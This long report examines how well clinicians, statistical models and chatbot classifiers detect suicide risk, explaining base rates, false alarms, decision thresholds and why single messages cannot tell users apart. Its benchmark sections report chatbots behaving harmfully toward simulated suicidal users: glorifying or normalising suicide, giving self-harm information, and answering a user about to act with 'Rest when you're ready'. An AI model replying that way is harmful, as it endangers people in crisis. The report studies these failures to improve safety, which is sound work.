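Clinicians' judgment does not do much better. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of clinicians' predictions about which patients would harm themselves after leaving hospital. The clinicians had classified 70% of the patients who later did so as not at risk. *Prediction of suicide attempts*, a study of 1,818 patients, scored clinicians by the AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who later attempts suicide than to one who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than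 chance, and 1 is perfect. The clinicians scored 0.67 for attempts within a month and 0.60 within six months.

### What people disclose beforehand

Many people who die by suicide did not mention suicidal thoughts when someone assessed them. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled 71 studies covering about 4.7 million people. Of those who later died by suicide, 41% had expressed suicidal thoughts at the earlier assessment. That percentage is the sensitivity of suicidal thoughts as a warning sign. Sensitivity was only 22% in studies outside psychiatric care, whose participants probably resemble a chatbot's users more closely.

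The follow-up often lasted years, and McHugh and colleagues think it likely that many of the other 59% began to have suicidal thoughts only later, so we can't assume they were hiding them. Still, roughly 50 to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not tell others, according to a review that Teismann and colleagues cite. In other studies they cite, between 11 and 17% of respondents said they had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan before their attempt. A program that reads messages can't detect suicidal thoughts that the user hasn't mentioned or hasn't yet had.

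In the studies that McHugh and colleagues could use for this calculation, 1.7% of people who expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide over about nine years. Among those outside psychiatric care, the figure was 0.3%. These percentages are positive predictive values, the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly. Plans were a stronger sign than thoughts: people who had reported a plan had about 8.5 times the odds of suicide of people who had not, compared with about three times for suicidal thoughts of an unspecified kind. Only four studies covered plans, but the result fits the earlier argument that planning adds something that more distress would not.

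### What statistical models add

Health systems have tried to predict suicide better by feeding large numbers of medical records into statistical models. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 such models, which drew on more than 14 million people. Most of the models had good overall accuracy, but for deaths by suicide, most had a positive predictive value of 1% or less, so at least 99 of every 100 people they flagged did not die by suicide in the period studied.

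Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, think researchers have become too pessimistic about prediction. They reviewed 167 models and found a median AUC of 0.81 in tests on new patients, similar to that of models doctors already use for heart disease. They single out five models that performed well. But researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 models on new patients, and nearly all the studies had a high risk of bias.

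The optimists and the pessimists are partly describing different things, because the AUC measures how well a model ranks people, while the positive predictive value also depends on how rare the outcome is. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, which introduced four of the five models that Seyedsalehi and colleagues favour, reports both. The 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicides in the next 90 days, so a clinic that offered extra help after those visits would reach nearly half of the people who were going to die. But only 0.26% of the patients in this group, or about one in 385, died by suicide within the 90 days, so how useful the model is depends on what the clinic plans to do with the other 384.

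More elaborate modelling has improved prediction only slightly. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* added detail about when events in patients' records happened. Among the 1% of visits with the highest risk scores, the share followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days rose from 10.4% to 11.1%.

### Hours instead of years

Most of this research assesses people once and then follows them over time. Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, instead questioned people several times a day on their phones. They studied two groups, 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year and 36 psychiatric inpatients. Each time, participants reported how strongly they wanted to kill themselves at that moment, how strongly they intended to, and how well they could resist the urge.

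More than a quarter of the answers differed by at least one standard deviation from the same person's answer a few hours earlier, and nearly everyone had at least one change that large. Hopelessness, loneliness and the feeling of being a burden also rose and fell within hours. They tended to be high when suicidal thoughts were strong, but were of limited use for predicting how those thoughts would change next.

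Predicting suicide only a few hours ahead is also harder because fewer people die by suicide in a day than in a year. Teismann and colleagues illustrate this with patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital, a group at unusually high risk. They combined published suicide rates with the accuracy that Large and colleagues had found, a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom a test correctly classifies as not at risk.

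| Time since leaving hospital | Deaths by suicide per 100,000 patients | False alarms for each correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8 | about 4,600 |
| 1 week | 60 | about 660 |
| 1 month | 170 | about 220 |
| 3 months | 280 | about 135 |
| 1 year | 480 | about 77 |

These are modelled figures, and the one for a single day is rough because nobody has measured a daily rate. The table also assumes that a test is equally accurate over a day and over a year. Supporters of short-term prediction dispute this, arguing that a test could be much more accurate over short periods if it used fresh information. Very few studies have tried this. According to Kleiman and colleagues, less than 1% of research on risk factors has looked at periods of a week or less.

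The newer results give the argument some support. Czyz, King and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological Momentary Assessments and Passive Sensing*, followed 102 young adults for eight weeks after a visit to an emergency department. They answered four short surveys a day and wore a sensor wristband. Models that used the surveys predicted the next day's suicidal thoughts well. The wristband data predicted them poorly, and adding it to the surveys did not help. *The Application of AI to Ecological Momentary Assessment Data in Suicide Research*, a review of 12 studies, reports average AUCs between 0.71 and 0.89. *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare*, published in June 2026, describes a similar result of about 0.80 from surveys taken twice a day, better than the same researchers got from background risk factors alone.

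Most of these models predict suicidal thoughts, not attempts. A model can also score well partly by learning which participants often have such thoughts, even if it can't predict when any of them will be in danger. Attempts are harder to study because they are rare even in high-risk groups. *One-Week Suicide Risk Prediction Using Real-Time Smartphone Monitoring* tracked the movements and app use of 225 patients for six months, and 18 of them attempted suicide, which leaves very few cases from which to learn a warning pattern.

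The best evidence on suicide attempts comes from a group in which they were common. In the study in which clinicians scored 0.67, 12.9% of patients attempted suicide within a month. Models that combined patients' survey answers with their medical records could identify two thirds of those who did, and *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* puts the models' positive predictive value at about 30%. This is far better than the 1% that Belsher and colleagues found for deaths, but only a little more than twice the rate of attempts in the group as a whole.

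### What a flag means among a million users

The base rate, or share of users who are in crisis, is much lower for a chatbot company. Suppose a company screens 1,000,000 users and 0.15% are in crisis, which is OpenAI's estimate of the weekly share of users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose also that its detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

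1. Of the million users, 1,500 are in crisis. The detector finds 90% of them, or 1,350, and misses 150.
2. The other 998,500 users are not in crisis. The detector wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,985.
3. It therefore flags 11,335 people in total, and 1,350 divided by 11,335 is about 12%.

So nearly nine in ten flags are false alarms, although the detector is right about 99% of the people who are not in crisis.

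Now suppose the company wants to find only people who are about to act, and that there are 10 of them in the million. The same detector finds nine and wrongly flags about 10,000 others, so about 0.1% of its flags are right. The figure of 10 is an assumption, but a plausible one. At the American suicide rate of 13 per 100,000 people a year, which Teismann and colleagues quote, two or three people in a million would die by suicide each week, and attempts are much more common than deaths.

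The detector's assumed accuracy is also generous. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, a 2025 meta-analysis, reports a pooled sensitivity of 80% and a pooled specificity of 83% for models that predict suicide attempts. The program that Broadbent and colleagues trained on crisis-service conversations had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 93%. The table applies these error rates to the same million users.

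| Detector | Users in crisis | Crises found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed (90% and 99%) | 1,500 | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Assumed (90% and 99%) | 10 | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Broadbent and colleagues (62% and 93%) | 1,500 | 930 | about 71,000 | 1.3% |
| Adolescent models (80% and 83%) | 1,500 | 1,200 | about 170,000 | 0.7% |

At the crisis service, about 60% of the flags from Broadbent and colleagues' program were right. Among the million chatbot users, only 1.3% of its flags would be right, even if its error rates were the same. This is because counsellors had rated 14.7% of the service's conversations as higher risk, about a hundred times the share assumed for the chatbot users. A company that reports how its detector performed on a test set full of crises therefore tells the public very little about how often its flags will be right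 in use.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the chatbot, because the adolescent models forecast an attempt that had not yet happened, whereas a detector of the kind OpenAI describes looks for planning or intent that the user has already put into words. Recognising a written plan is easier than forecasting an act, and many conversations are about things like recipes or spreadsheets, which give a detector no reason to raise an alarm. Its specificity may therefore well exceed 99%. But for half of its flags to be correct, it would need a specificity of about 99.87% if 1,500 users were in crisis, and about 99.999% if only 10 were.

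### How likely a crisis must be before stepping in

A flag that is wrong most of the time can still be worth acting on, depending on what the action is. Let *q* be the probability that a user is in crisis. *B* is the net benefit of stepping in if they are, and *C* is the cost of stepping in if they are not. Doing nothing counts as zero. On average, stepping in gains *qB* and loses (1 − *q*)*C*, so it is worthwhile when

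*qB* > (1 − *q*)*C*.

Adding *qC* to both sides gives *q*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

*q* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a false alarm does as much harm as a real rescue does good, the company should step in only when a crisis is more likely than not. If the benefit of a rescue is 99 times the harm of a false alarm, a probability above 1% is enough. The benefit, *B*, is net of any harm that the step does to a person who really is in crisis. If a step does such a person more harm than good, no probability justifies it.

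The threshold can vary widely between actions, as this example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the annoyance of an unnecessary question, such as "When you say you can't do this anymore, do you mean you're thinking about suicide?", counts as 1, and the benefit of asking someone in crisis counts as 2,000, assuming that asking does no harm in itself. The threshold for asking is then 1/2,001, or about 0.05%. A police visit might do more good in a real crisis, say 10,000, but an unnecessary one can frighten or injure someone who was only venting, so suppose that harm counts as 5,000. The threshold for a police visit is then 5,000/15,000, or about 33%.

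A flagged user has a 12% probability of being about to act, which is far above the threshold for the question but far below the threshold for the visit. If only 10 users were about to act, the probability after a flag would fall to about 0.1%, which is still high enough to justify the question. But the formula doesn't justify asking everyone. In the first example, the detector missed 150 crises among nearly 989,000 unflagged users, so the probability for any one of them is about 0.015%, below even the threshold for the question.

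According to *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, an economic study of American primary care found that a safety plan with follow-up telephone calls was worth its cost if at least 0.8% of the flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide. The threshold was 1.7% for a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more expensive. A clinic could therefore be wrong about 99 of every 100 patients it telephoned and still be spending its money well. These thresholds weigh health against money, and leave out much of the harm a police visit can do to the person who receives it.

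The formula needs a trustworthy *q*, and few models provide one. Developers had checked calibration for only 15 of the 167 models that Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed. In a well-calibrated model, for example, the outcome happens to about 12% of the people given a 12% risk. Even some of the better models for suicide deaths overestimated the risk two- to fourfold among the patients with the highest scores. Such an error hardly matters when deciding whether to ask a question, where the threshold is 0.05%, but it could easily put someone over the threshold for a police visit.

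*C* can also grow with use. Clinicians who see too many false alarms start to ignore alarms, and a user who gets the same question every time they complain about work may stop saying how they feel, which would help hide a later crisis.

Some clinicians prefer not to rely on a probability at all. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence tells clinicians not to sort people into low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or decide who gets treatment. Teismann and colleagues suggest responding to what is already present, such as intent, planning and how close the person is to acting, much as a doctor takes chest pain seriously without first estimating who will die. They concede that this doesn't remove the statistical problem, because most people who seem severely suicidal will survive and some who seem less suicidal will die. Their approach and the formula both support offering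 help with little downside to many people and requiring a much stronger justification for coercion.

Asking users directly also provides new evidence. Suppose the company's chatbot asks all 11,335 flagged users whether they are thinking about suicide, and 60% of those in crisis say yes, as do 5% of the others. Then 810 people in crisis and about 500 others say yes, and the probability of crisis among them is about 62%, up from 12%. Among those who say no, it falls only to about 5%, because 540 people in crisis also say no.

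## What goes wrong when a system judges one message at a time?

The calculations for a million users took the detector's error rates as given, but in practice those rates depend on how much of the conversation the detector receives. The simplest detector, a single-turn classifier, labels one message as risky or not without reading anything before or after it. It needs little enough time and computing power to run on every message, and it works well on a message like "I am going to end my life tonight", but User B has written nothing that explicit.

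### How a single-turn classifier works

Developers usually build one in four steps:

1. They collect thousands of messages, and people (or, increasingly, a language model) label each one, for instance as "risk" or "no risk".
2. A program turns each message into numbers. Older programs count words. Newer ones use a neural network, which can represent the same word differently in different sentences.
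3. Training adjusts the program until it gives high scores to the messages labelled "risk" and low scores to the rest. It can then give any new message a score between 0 and 1.
4. The developers choose a cut-off, and the system flags every message that scores at or above it.

Suppose a classifier gives the explicit statement above a score of 0.97 and "This homework makes me want to die" a score of 0.55. The message that A and B both sent gets 0.35, and B's later message, that everything is settled and they feel calm, gets 0.02. These scores are invented, but their order is realistic. A cut-off of 0.5 flags the explicit statement and the student's message about homework. Lowering it to 0.3 also flags A and B. The company would have to lower it to 0.02 to catch B's calm message, and would then flag a great many ordinary messages too.

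### What the labels measured

Facebook took the usual first step of working with experts to list words and phrases associated with suicide. But people use the same words in other contexts. *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* gives the example of someone saying they have so much homework they want to kill themselves. Facebook then switched to machine learning, which at first had the same problem. According to Facebook (2018), "kill", "die" and "goodbye" are so common in harmless posts that the early model raised too many false alarms to be useful to the human reviewers. The tool also came to use worried comments from friends and family as a signal.

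Academic researchers had no access to Facebook's data and worked mostly with public posts. *MHDash* (Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues, 2026) traces this work from early studies of Twitter and Reddit to the CLPsych shared tasks, in which research teams competed on Reddit posts that experts had rated for suicide risk. The programs improved, moving from counting words that signal distress to using neural networks that process whole sentences, but most still judged one text at a time.

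The labels in such datasets record what a rater thought of a post. The rater could not question the writer and usually could not find out what the writer did next, so a classifier's accuracy on these posts is its rate of agreement with the raters. If the identical messages from A and B were both in the dataset, a consistent rater would give them the same label. A classifier that reproduced that label would be scored as correct on both messages, even though it had either missed B or raised a false alarm about A.

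Joseph Franklin, whose team pooled 50 years of research on risk factors, told Scientific American that "there's just not a lot you can tell from text" because people mention suicide for many different reasons.

Some newer systems use a large language model to analyse the message instead of only scoring it. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes one that fills in separate fields for suicidal intent, distress, a plan, metaphor and hints of farewell. In an illustrative output for "The world would be better off without me", it records suicidal intent but no plan. The message expresses a feeling of being a burden and perhaps a wish to be dead, but it doesn't mention any intention to act. On the Columbia scale, a wish to be dead is the first level, and suicidal intent without a specific plan is the fourth. The output looks like a clinical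 assessment even though the writer hasn't answered any questions.

### Crises that look harmless

A message can carry risk even if every sentence in it is ordinary. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* with a message whose writer says they have just lost their job and then asks a factual question. The facts are harmless for most people to have but could help someone planning suicide. The study counted a reply as inappropriate if it supplied them. A psychiatrist on the team wrote this and nine other test messages, two for each of five symptoms, including suicidal thoughts, delusions and mania.

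With instructions that the researchers had drawn from clinical guidelines, the models, which included GPT-4o and several of Meta's Llama models, replied appropriately to the messages about suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time. Across all ten messages, no model did as well as a group of 16 human therapists, who responded appropriately 93% of the time. In one reply, GPT-4o said it was sorry about the job and then answered the question. In another, it suggested contacting a mental health professional but still answered. Sympathy was a reasonable reply to the job loss and facts were a reasonable reply to the question, but the danger came from the combination of the two.

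The problem is often harder than in this test, which puts the job loss and the question in the same message. If the user had mentioned the job loss an hour earlier, a single-turn classifier would receive only the question. The test also measures only missed symptoms, not false alarms, because all ten messages were meant to indicate a symptom. A model that refused to answer any factual question from an unemployed person would have done very well on the job-loss message.

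Newer models do better on tests of this kind. Rosebud, a company that makes an AI journal, included the job-loss message among five single-message tests, and in an early round the models simply answered the question 86% of the time. The latest results in Rosebud's *Introducing CARE* cover 41 models, each of which answered every test ten times. Rosebud counts a reply as a critical failure if it contains information usable for self-harm, even if it also recommends a helpline. GPT-4o failed in 40% of its replies, GPT-6 Astra in 18% and Claude Opus 5 in 8%, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4.7 never failed.

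These percentages combine all five tests, so they don't show how each model now handles the job-loss message. Progress has also been uneven, since the older GPT-5.2 failed less often than GPT-6 Astra. The message has been public since 2025, so developers may have trained their models on it. If they did, a good result is only weak evidence that a model would handle other indirect messages well.

Other neutral requests are also ambiguous on their own. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter to their parents may be planning a holiday or a suicide. The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that, in these simulations, recent models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide, but most were still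 too willing to help with farewell notes and similar tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. The models had access to the earlier messages but often failed to connect them with the request. A classifier that received only the request could not have made that connection. Clinician-led tests by the company Mpathic, described in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), also found that the leading chatbots mostly avoid dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggle with subtle or gradual signs.

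### What happened with 2,000 single messages

In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test. They collected about 239,000 user inputs from 12 public datasets and defined six kinds of crisis: suicidal ideation, self-harm, acute anxiety, thoughts of violence, drug or alcohol problems (including withdrawal), and risk-taking. A seventh label marked inputs with no crisis.

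Four experts labelled a sample of 206 inputs and agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When one expert called a message an anxiety crisis, another called it no crisis about half the time. The experts had similar disagreements about risk-taking but rarely confused the other categories. A classifier trained on labels like these can't learn a clear boundary between severe anxiety and a crisis, because the experts didn't agree on one.

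GPT-4o mini then labelled 2,046 further inputs. It found no crisis in about 60% of them and suicidal ideation in 380, but violent thoughts in only 21, so the study provides little evidence about violence. Five models answered each input three times without conversation history, and GPT-4o mini graded the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

The share of harmful replies ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast. These averages are low partly because most of the inputs were not crises. When the input expressed suicidal ideation, 6.4% of Grok 4 Fast's replies were harmful, compared with 0.35% of GPT-5 nano's. For self-harm inputs, Grok 4 Fast's share was 17.5%.

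The models generally replied well when users stated their distress openly, but less well when users only hinted at it or asked for information that could help them hurt themselves. Replies to these requests for information were often neutral and accurate, and some amounted to instructions, occasionally after a short warning. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues add that the models gave these replies even though they could label the same kind of input as a crisis.

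A correct label doesn't guarantee a safe reply. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight models in *Risk and Refusal*. Telling a model that a message expressed suicidal ideation made it more willing to engage with the user, but did not reliably make its reply safer. Giving it a response protocol written by clinicians did reliably make its reply safer. A company that improves only its classifier may therefore improve safety less than it expects.

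The results of *Between Help and Harm* depend heavily on GPT-4o mini, which chose the labels and graded the replies. Its grades differed from a human expert's by more than one point about 16% of the time, compared with about 5% between two experts. Some labels are also debatable. One input labelled as violent thoughts was a single sentence asking how to cause a minor ear complaint in someone else. The writer may have been angry, curious or working on a story. The researchers do not claim that their categories predict what anyone will do.

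### Coded words, other languages and calm

Classifiers can also miss a message because they were trained on few like it. Many people on social media write "unalive" to avoid filters that look for "suicide" or "kill", and a word list will miss the term until somebody adds it. Teenagers abbreviate "kill myself" to "kms", often as a joke, so adding every new code causes more false alarms.

There is little evidence for languages other than English. *Between Help and Harm* covers only English. A 2026 classifier for teenagers' messages, described below, was trained on data from English speakers, and its developers removed words in non-Latin scripts before training. That step would have deleted a sentence in Arabic or Hindi from the middle of an English conversation before the classifier could score it.

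B's calm message is harder to catch than any of these because no vocabulary is missing. A classifier that has learned to associate risk with expressions of pain will give a low score to a message without them, and the score will be lowest just when B has stopped wavering. A system can detect the change from distress to calm only by comparing at least two messages.

### Harmless messages that look like crises

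Joking about death is common, especially among young people. Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Casual From Critical*, trained classifiers on private Instagram messages donated by 151 Americans aged 13 to 21. Annotators who could read the whole thread had sorted the conversations about self-harm or suicide by whether the writer was disclosing their own experience, discussing someone else's, or exaggerating and joking. The best classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model.

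The model was 99% accurate at detecting whether a message concerned self-harm or suicide at all. This task is mostly topic recognition, so flagging a joke about suicide over homework counts as a correct detection. When the researchers removed the obvious keywords, accuracy fell to 88%. Sorting messages into the three classes was harder. The model was 89% accurate when it saw single messages and 91% accurate when it also saw 15 to 20 messages of the surrounding conversation. The results for each class differ much more than these two averages suggest.

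| What the message was about | Correctly identified from one message | Correctly identified with surrounding conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's own self-harm or suicidal thoughts | 73% | 79% |
| Someone else's | 78% | 95% |
| Exaggeration or humour | 97% | 94% |

Given a single message, the model recognised nearly all the exaggeration but missed more than a quarter of the genuine disclosures. Of the 83 errors that Qadir and colleagues list, 39 were genuine disclosures classified as exaggeration and only 15 were the reverse. Developers who try to stop a classifier from overreacting to jokes may end up with one that mistakes a crisis for a joke. The model may also have missed disclosures simply because jokes were very common in its training data, but this is hard to check because the paper gives conflicting counts for the classes.

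The surrounding conversation helped most with messages about other people. Some of the other corrections depended on the other person's reply. In one exchange, the model classified a statement about suicide as a joke until it was also given the reply, in which a friend pleaded with the writer not to do it. Facebook's tool also looked for worried comments. In a chatbot conversation, however, the only replies are the chatbot's own. If the chatbot has already mistaken B for someone who is venting, its cheerful replies will make the conversation look safer than it is.

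Some false alarms come from ordinary vocabulary. American athletes call a sprinting drill "suicides", and one of the donated conversations was about running them on a hot track. Others come from quotation or fiction. Someone who pastes in a song lyric to ask what it means, or who is writing a novel in which a character says goodbye, may send the same words as a person in crisis. Fiction is especially hard to handle because people can also use it to talk about themselves, so a rule that exempts all stories would miss some people in crisis.

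A person who is worried about a friend also uses alarming words. They may need advice urgently, but a reply that assumes they are suicidal themselves doesn't address their concern. In 15 of the errors that Qadir and colleagues list, the model mistook talk about someone else's self-harm or suicide for exaggeration. That is probably worse for the friend than giving the user a helpline number as if they were the one at risk.

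### Past crises

"I tried to kill myself when I was nineteen" may come from someone who is in danger again or from someone explaining why they volunteer at a youth club. Until recently, benchmarks for crisis detection did not record whether a crisis was current or past. In *CRADLE Bench*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) released 600 examples labelled by clinicians, and they describe their benchmark as the first to label when a crisis occurred.

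A past crisis does raise the risk of another, so ignoring it would also be a mistake. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that one model, in its first reply, acknowledged risk for 85% of prompts that mentioned past self-injury without suicidal intent, but for only 27% of those that mentioned past suicidal thoughts. Both estimates are imprecise, with ranges of 68 to 94% and 16 to 43%, but the gap is too large to be chance and has no obvious clinical reason.

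*FirstAidBench*, a small benchmark with no named authors, scores models separately on noticing late-stage suicidal planning hidden in an everyday task and on not treating ordinary messages as a crisis when the user has a history of mental health problems. GPT-5.4 scored 93% on the first measure and 15% on the second, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 56% and 81%. This looks like the trade-off from setting a cut-off, with GPT-5.4 reacting too readily and DeepSeek-V3.2 not readily enough. But a model can also be bad at both tasks, since two models scored zero on each.

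### Why no cut-off can separate A from B

Better training can reduce many of these errors. A larger model may correctly treat "suicides" as a sprinting drill and account for how a job loss can change the meaning of a question. But better training can't help a model distinguish A's message from B's, because the two are identical.

Suppose 1,000 people send "I can't do this anymore. I'm so tired." and five of them are in crisis. A classifier that scores only the text gives all 1,000 the same score. If that score reaches the cut-off, the system flags everyone, finding all five crises but raising 995 false alarms (100% sensitivity, 0% specificity). If the score falls below the cut-off, the system flags nobody and misses all five (0% sensitivity, 100% specificity).

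Flagging some of the senders at random doesn't help. If the system flags a share *r* of them, it will on average flag a share *r* of those in crisis and leave a share 1 − *r* of the others unflagged. Sensitivity and specificity still add up to 100%, the same as with a coin toss.

With unlimited training data and perfect labels, the classifier would give the message a score of 0.5%, the true share of its senders who are in crisis. Under the invented numbers used earlier, that is ten times the threshold for asking a question but far below the threshold for a police visit. The system would have good reason to ask both A and B what they meant, but it would need their answers, or something else they had written, to tell them apart.

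## Why does one fixed way of responding fail in both directions?

If a company can't tell A from B by their message, it could adopt a fixed response policy and send both the same kind of reply. It might comfort everyone who sounds distressed, give them all a helpline number, or refuse to discuss suicide with anyone. In the last example, a reply chosen for the 995 people who are not in crisis may be dangerous for the five who are, and a reply chosen for the five gives the other 995 something they didn't need and may dislike. How much harm this does depends on the policy.

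### Always comfort

Comfort suits A. The evidence about B comes mostly from companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer users a friend or a fictional character to talk to. These apps come closer than other chatbots to always responding with comfort.

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, compared companion chatbots with general-purpose ones using a test called MIRROR-Eval. Most of the team works at the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore government agency. They invented six users, ranging from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, and wrote two versions of each. In the ideation version, the user has passive thoughts of suicide but no specific plan. In the planning version, the user has settled on a means or a time. A language model played each user for 20 turns against eight set-ups: Replika, three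 Character.AI characters and four general-purpose chatbots. The team ran ten conversations for each combination, 960 in total.

A second model, GPT-5.4, checked every chatbot reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as glorifying suicide or taking the place of professional care, and seven kinds of protective behaviour. One reply could receive several flags. Liao and colleagues call the harm in a conversation "high-intensity" if the chatbot's replies received at least five flags for harmful behaviour in total.

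| Chatbot | Conversations with high-intensity harm | Average harmful flags, ideation | Average harmful flags, planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% | 12 | 18 |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 15 | 20 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 11 | 21 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 9 | 15 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3 | 1 |
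| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | under 2 | under 2 |

The companion apps did worse when the user had a plan. Replika's harmful flags tripled and those of the "Best Friend" doubled. Grok's rate of high-intensity harm rose from 65% at ideation to 100% at planning (all 60 conversations). GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23.3% to 10.0%.

One likely reason is that comfort can turn into agreement, as in the validation spirals described earlier, and agreement is more dangerous when the user has a plan. In 170 of the companion apps' 240 planning conversations, at least one reply glorified or normalised suicide, moved the user towards acting, or gave harmful instructions. When the simulated widow said she was about to act, Replika replied "Rest when you're ready", as if she were going to bed.

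Better detection alone would not have fixed this. Grok fully recognised the danger in 85% of its conversations and still had one of the highest rates of harm. After the widow said she sometimes wished God would take her, Grok told her "It's not a bad or selfish thought", declined to suggest a doctor and offered to listen at any hour of the night. GPT-5.4 classified the risk in that conversation as recognised. Across the four general-purpose chatbots, recognising the danger was only weakly associated with fewer harmful replies (correlation −0.165).

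Warmth doesn't explain all of this harm. Some of it was contempt, and even the "Therapist" mocked a man who said he was tired of being a burden. The general-purpose chatbots also listened without judgment more often than the companion apps did, about 11 times per conversation at ideation compared with 7. The two groups differed more in how often they referred users to crisis help. The general-purpose chatbots did so in 82.9% of ideation conversations and 96.7% of planning conversations, compared with 5.4% and 17.9% for the companion apps.

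A smaller study found a similar gap for Replika. Researchers ran ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Replika through suicide-risk scenarios that worsened over seven days, according to *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), an article from the maker of a mental health app. On the last and most dangerous day, ChatGPT referred the user to human support in all nine of its runs, DeepSeek in four and Replika in one.

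MIRROR-Eval has important limits. GPT-5.4 judged all the conversations, and it comes from the same company as GPT-5.5. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the labels and largely agreed with them, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. The judge may also detect harm more readily when a user is explicit about a plan, which would exaggerate the rise at planning, although GPT-5.5 and Gemini improved under the same judge. The simulated users were set in Singapore, and their language included Singlish, the local variety of English. Chatbots trained mainly for American users may handle them differently. The simulated users were also all suicidal, so the test can't show how much the same comfort would help A.

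### Always give a helpline

A helpline number is easy to display, and it could put B in touch with a person who can ask questions and stay on the line. Some American states now require a crisis protocol by law. But a company that gives the number to everyone in distress must still decide who is in distress, or else show it to every user, including those asking about sore throats.

ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, illustrates the problem. It has a banner that says help is available and links to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested when the banner appears, using seven scenarios in which a user reports suicidal thoughts. Each scenario had one version with medical findings, such as blood tests, and one without. Each of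 these 14 versions had 16 variants, which differed in details such as the user's race and sex. The banner appeared for at least one variant of four versions and never appeared for the other ten.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release about the study, states that the banner failed to appear when users described "specific plans for self-harm", but the study compared users who had thought of a method with users who had not. Thinking of a method is the third level on the Columbia scale, and planning is the fifth. The counts in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* add up to a banner in 16 of 96 replies (17%) when the user had a method in mind and 25 of 128 (20%) when they had none. Two scenarios produced 39 of the 41 banners. This is thin evidence for the researchers' claim that the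 banner's behaviour was "inverted relative to clinical severity", and it doesn't show whether a plan makes the banner less likely.

There is much better evidence that the banner is erratic. In one scenario, a 27-year-old had thought of a suicide method. The banner appeared in all 16 variants when he described only his symptoms and history, and in none when the message also included normal test results. Normal blood tests are no reason to think someone is safer from suicide. Even without the banner, the reply told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the study's physicians had judged acceptable.

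OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use the tool, according to Medical Brief. The test prompts did require the chatbot to pick one of four lettered answers without asking clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the objection some support, but for a different result of the same study, that ChatGPT Health underrated 52% of medical emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same emergency cases to six other models, and the share underrated ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the format. They tested neither ChatGPT Health nor its banner, so the banner result stands, at least for the version available in January 2026.

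The model's own confidence rating would probably not be a better trigger for the banner. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high 95.6% of the time, including all 23 times they underrated an emergency.

Chatbots can also recognise a crisis but give incomplete directions to help. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, published in TIME on 9 October 2026, Nix (2026) reported new research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer people to resources. The research was almost certainly *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which Scale AI released that month with the same finding. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 short conversations about suicide and self-harm, and approved a list of what a good reply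 to each should contain. A panel of three AI models checked the replies of 25 chatbots against these lists. In 35.3% of the conversations where a chatbot met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step that the clinicians wanted for getting the person help.

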